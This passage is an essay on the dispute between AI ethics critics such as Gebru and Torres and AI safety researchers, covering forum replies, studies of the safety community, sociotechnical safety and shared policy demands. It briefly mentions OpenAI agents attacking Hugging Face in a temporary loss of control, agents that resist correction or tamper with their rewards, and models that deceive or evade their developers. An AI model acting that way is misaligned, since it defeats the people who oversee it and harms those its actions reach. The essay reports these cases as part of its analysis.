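AlgorithmWatch works mainly on present harms, including discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI, but says it takes current through long-term risks seriously. It objects to making AGI the only focus. It thinks work on present harms and work on long-term risks could in theory inform each other, but not when people use calculations that always give extinction more weight. Loi and colleagues even say that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without abandoning their method.

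Their own best argument suggests that concern about extinction need not crowd out present harms. They describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy, leaving countries unable to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They think longtermists neglect this path because it is harder to model than a machine that escapes control, though they admit that showing such a bias would take more research. If this path is plausible, a consistent longtermist would have to give present abuses great weight, because even a small effect on the risk of extinction would count for a lot, which is the reasoning Torres finds so objectionable.

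AlgorithmWatch's own work doesn't depend on that reasoning. It studied chatbots during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates. Voters there had reason to want this fixed before the next election, whatever they thought about the long-term future.

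## How safety researchers have answered, and proposals for common ground

Most replies to Gebru and Torres have appeared in magazines, blogs and forums. Many come from people who comment on AI safety rather than work on it, such as the writer Brennan and the sociologist Hughes. The safety researchers who have replied have mostly discussed whether the danger from AI is real and whether it distracts from other harms, and have said much less about eugenics.

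### From dismissal to reform

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, gave one of the more dismissive answers in a September 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum titled "'X distracts from Y' as a thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics". Rivalry between groups may well play a part in the dispute, but pointing it out doesn't settle whether Britain's safety institute would otherwise have kept working on discrimination. The title also explains a complaint by the motives behind it, and members of his community object when Gebru and Torres treat the community's views in a similar way.

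Others considered not replying. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, another post on the forum, calls Gebru and Margaret Mitchell natural allies and says that Google dismissed them unfairly. But its author suspects that Gebru has already made up her mind, and wonders whether answering her would only "draw more attention and more fire". As one option, the author suggests replying mainly for the benefit of onlookers.

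In a 2023 forum thread, *Two important recent AI talks Gebru and Lazar*, the poster linked to a lecture by Gebru on eugenics and AGI, and predicted that readers would largely agree with her explanation, about 47 minutes in, of why AGI is inherently unsafe. Readers voted the post down to −7. One commenter classed the lecture as "bad on purpose to make you click". Another, who gave the most careful reply in the thread, thought this very unfair. That commenter had only skimmed the lecture from the 37th minute, where Gebru turns from criticising effective altruism and related movements to AGI itself, and so had skipped most of the argument about eugenics.

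The same commenter said Gebru was wrong to claim that people in AI safety encourage others to work at AGI companies. The commenter conceded the point after somebody else noted that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that effective altruists founded, was advertising jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

This commenter also conceded that hype about AGI encourages companies to race, as Gebru had argued. The commenter reasoned that an arms race makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive advantage, and today's customers can easily switch from one model to another. The commenter also agreed that Gebru was right to ask whether people in AI safety could be trusted with the power they might gain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had apparently once hoped to build an AGI and use it to stop anyone else from building one, and the commenter doubted that it was qualified to do that.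 The thread does not identify the commenters as safety researchers, but these concessions bear directly on the critics' claims about accountability.

Some researchers have made concessions under their own names. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan conceded in the title of a 2023 TIME article that the risk of doomsday "doesn't mean we shouldn't talk about present harms too". Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, went further in a 2024 post, "Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies". He argued that the AI safety community tends to gather money, influence and positions for itself, and that outsiders naturally resist a group that does this. In *JWS's Shortform*, a review of forum posts, the commentator JWS praises Ngo's advice to concentrate on legitimacy and competence, and says that the field had a "legitimacy problem". Gebru might welcome Ngo's conclusion, although his argument does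 not depend on accepting any of the claims about eugenics.

In a July 2024 essay, Yoshua Bengio defended the forecast of catastrophic risk itself, arguing that people who dismiss it lack sound arguments. He said that AI was improving at an unpredictable rate and that nobody knew how to make sure a powerful system's goals would be compatible with people's. This is the best answer to the genealogical argument, because Julian Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether either claim is true. It doesn't answer the complaint that the companies warning of danger are also creating it, and Bengio is not well placed to defend those companies, since he has signed letters asking them to stop.

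### How the AI safety community forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton examined the AI safety community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which appeared in 2024 in *First Monday*, the journal that published Gebru and Torres. To learn how the community's social habits, ideas and organisations keep it going, they studied its online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

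In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explains how the project began. The researchers started in 2022 with the Future Fund, which gave away money from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The community was not very large then, but rich. Many members had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy and had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Much of the work was voluntary. People posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it because they all thought the problem was urgent.

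Ahmed also describes how the community set up its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations. A polling organisation might ask the public whether AI will kill everyone, giving journalists and officials a statistic to cite. In her view, the community uses such institutions exactly as their designers intended, and its rapid success shows how fragile the older institutions were.

The study helps to explain the replies to Gebru and Torres, although it is not about them. When a journal article attacks their field, academics may feel obliged to answer in the journal, but people whose colleagues, readers and funders are all on the same forums have little reason to. Members of these forums are also used to arguing about probabilities and mechanisms, which the history of an idea does not supply. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building a separate intellectual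 world, these researchers escaped some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

The study's reception is a small example. When somebody posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, nobody discussed whether the findings were true. One reader complained that the text came in large blocks and didn't state its main point, the poster replied that it wasn't their paper, and a third comment was about formatting.

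But Ahmed and her colleagues started with organisations that an effective altruist had chosen to fund, so they were bound to find a field full of effective altruism. They also deliberately left the AI ethics community out of their study, so they can't show that that community is any more open to outsiders. Its members also have books, conferences and funders in common.

### What each camp says about the other

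In *Views on AI aren't binary*, which first appeared in 2023, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) tried to set out the whole dispute fairly. They considered the subject so sensitive that they withheld some references to protect individuals and did not name the people who had commented on drafts.

Critics complain that AI safety advocates put numbers on catastrophes without evidence, come from a narrow and privileged section of society, and attract money and officials' attention that should go to people whom AI is already harming. Some AI ethics researchers also say that safety advocates dismissed their expertise, and that companies punished some researchers for pointing out harm from algorithms. Many of these companies now invest heavily in the safety camp's concerns, or at least voice support for them.

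Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the possibility of uncontrollable AI as a fetish or a religion instead of arguing against it. If AI could become uncontrollable, they say, fixing only today's algorithms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They also think critics underestimated the technology by calling language models "spicy autocorrect", and events have supported them on this point.

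Bristow and colleagues think many of the disagreements stem from one about how likely AI is to escape human control. In 2024 AI safety researchers generally expected people to eventually build agents they could not control, while AI ethics researchers thought the chance of this was negligible for the foreseeable future. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes it hard to argue that the chance of a temporary loss of control is negligible, though it doesn't show that people will lose control permanently.

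The camps also differ in their values. Bristow and colleagues describe AI safety as mainly utilitarian, because its research aims to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. AI ethics prioritizes people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Researchers from the two camps could therefore agree on the probability of every harm and still disagree about how to spend a grant.

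The essay suggests settling factual disputes by testing them, as Hoes and Gilardi did with their experiments on distraction. It also suggests being a "surprising validator", someone who openly agrees with the other side when it is right. The forum commenter who accepted Gebru's point about arms races did this, and readers have more reason to trust that admission than the same remark from one of her friends.

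Some AI ethics researchers want safety researchers to acknowledge, before the two groups cooperate, that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real. This should be fairly easy to grant, because a warning that benefits companies can still be correct. A warning about an influenza epidemic, for example, helps vaccine manufacturers.

### Wider ideas of safety

Other proposals would change what "AI safety" means. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that purely technical research could not limit the dangers of advanced AI. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. They also noted that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that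 dealt with harm from existing products.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients a doctor should see first. A technical test might check whether the model follows its instructions and ranks old cases correctly. A sociotechnical study would also examine whether nurses have time to question the ranking, who gets the blame if they overrule it, and whether the hospital bought the model to employ fewer nurses. These issues matter as much for a system that might deceive its operators as for one that is biased, because in both cases somebody has to notice the problem and be free to act on it.

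In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting at Stanford where safety researchers talked with people who work on fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the meeting. Lazar shares the critics' objection to a narrow idea of safety but rejects the TESCREAL account as one-sided, which shows that the objection doesn't depend on the critics' history of the field.

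In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined what safety research consists of, drawing mainly on peer-reviewed work. They searched two databases for AI papers with forms of "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and added others by following references from influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found.

They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted images or wrongly labelled data that make a program unreliable. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included theoretical work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and a few papers on extinction. They conclude that AI safety largely continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe. In their view, defining it by existential risk shuts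 out researchers who don't share that concern and leads people who doubt the risk to resist useful safety measures.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method made this result likely. A search for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data. Each paper had to give safety as part of its motivation, but some of the researchers may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out forums and most preprints, where much of the work on losing control of AI appears. They acknowledge these gaps. They found engineering research by searching journals, whereas Ahmed's group found a movement by starting from one rich donor. Both kinds of work exist, but neither study can measure how much of the field each makes up.

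In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend an even wider definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, *Gender Shades*, Gebru's study of face-analysis software, would be AI safety research.

Not everyone wants "safety" to cover so much. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, from March 2024, the venture capital executive Mike Solana calls the confusion of terms "totally absurd". He contrasts the survival of civilisation with whether an image generator shows enough women in headscarves when someone asks for a picture of a car mechanic. Choosing such a trivial example helps his case, which would have been harder to make with a wrongful arrest. But under a broad definition, a company could work on whichever harm was cheapest to reduce and truthfully report progress on "safety", which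 would make safetywashing easier. Anyone using the word in a law or budget would have to specify which harms it covers.

### How far apart the researchers are

Two studies from 2026 measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each paper by whether it used terms from a list of safety keywords, a list of ethics keywords or both, and traced who had written together. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a camp rose to 89.7%.

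The division looks less severe among individual researchers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. Some may only have used a word from the other list in passing, but the figure suggests that many researchers are interested in both subjects, even if they seldom write with people from the other side.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that had already happened, while safety papers dealt more with what AI systems might become able to do. Both often discussed transparency, the difficulty of reproducing results, and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting from such shared problems and leaving their philosophical differences unresolved.

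They warn against having one camp handle fairness and another handle control, with neither looking at how the two affect each other. Some toxic-language filters, for example, wrongly flag African American English. A safety team could count such a filter as a success because it blocks abuse, and never learn that it also silences people who have done nothing wrong.

### Demands that both camps make

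People who disagree about the danger can still support the same law. In April 2023, two weeks after she and her co-authors criticized the pause letter, Gebru signed a policy brief urging the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute was also lobbying for this. Bristow and colleagues cite open letters on this subject, and calls to protect independent researchers who test companies' models, as examples of successful collaboration.

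| Shared demand | Safety researchers' main reason | The critics' main reason | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on building AGI | People could lose control of it | Nobody can test it, and it concentrates power | Whether superintelligence is a real prospect |
| Independent audits | To find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | To find discrimination and other harm to the public | What auditors should look for |
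| Liability for harm | To make companies careful before a disaster | To make companies answer to people they have already harmed | Whether enforcing existing law would be enough |

Of the proposals for common ground, the demand for limits on AI has grown strongest. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

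The condition about scientific agreement resembles Gebru and Torres's argument that engineers should not build what they can't test. Torres also wants research on AGI to stop, perhaps permanently. But Gebru and her co-authors objected in 2023 that the pause letter spread "AI hype", and the same objection applies to a statement that treats superintelligence as something companies might build.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would ban developing and deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Sanders cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and in the same statement attacks the greed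 of "Big Tech oligarchs" and asks for a moratorium on data centres. He evidently thinks that fear of AI is compatible with wanting to restrain the people who own it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley who wants companies to immediately stop training new frontier models, similarly argues that a pause would take power from the industry's leaders and let democratic government set the agenda.

The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejects the alliance's premise. She wrote in November 2026 that the danger was "technofascists" rather than software, and that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." By then general models had helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. That doesn't make superintelligence inevitable, but it makes such a flat denial hard to justify. Her concern about who controls the technology doesn't depend on that denial, because governments and employers can use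 existing systems for surveillance.

Someone who shares that concern could still support much of the Sanders and Casar bill, since a pause and a new regulator would restrain the companies whether or not superintelligence is possible. The disagreement would return when the new agency's director had to decide whether inspectors should look first for models that evade their developers or for software that turns away Black tenants.
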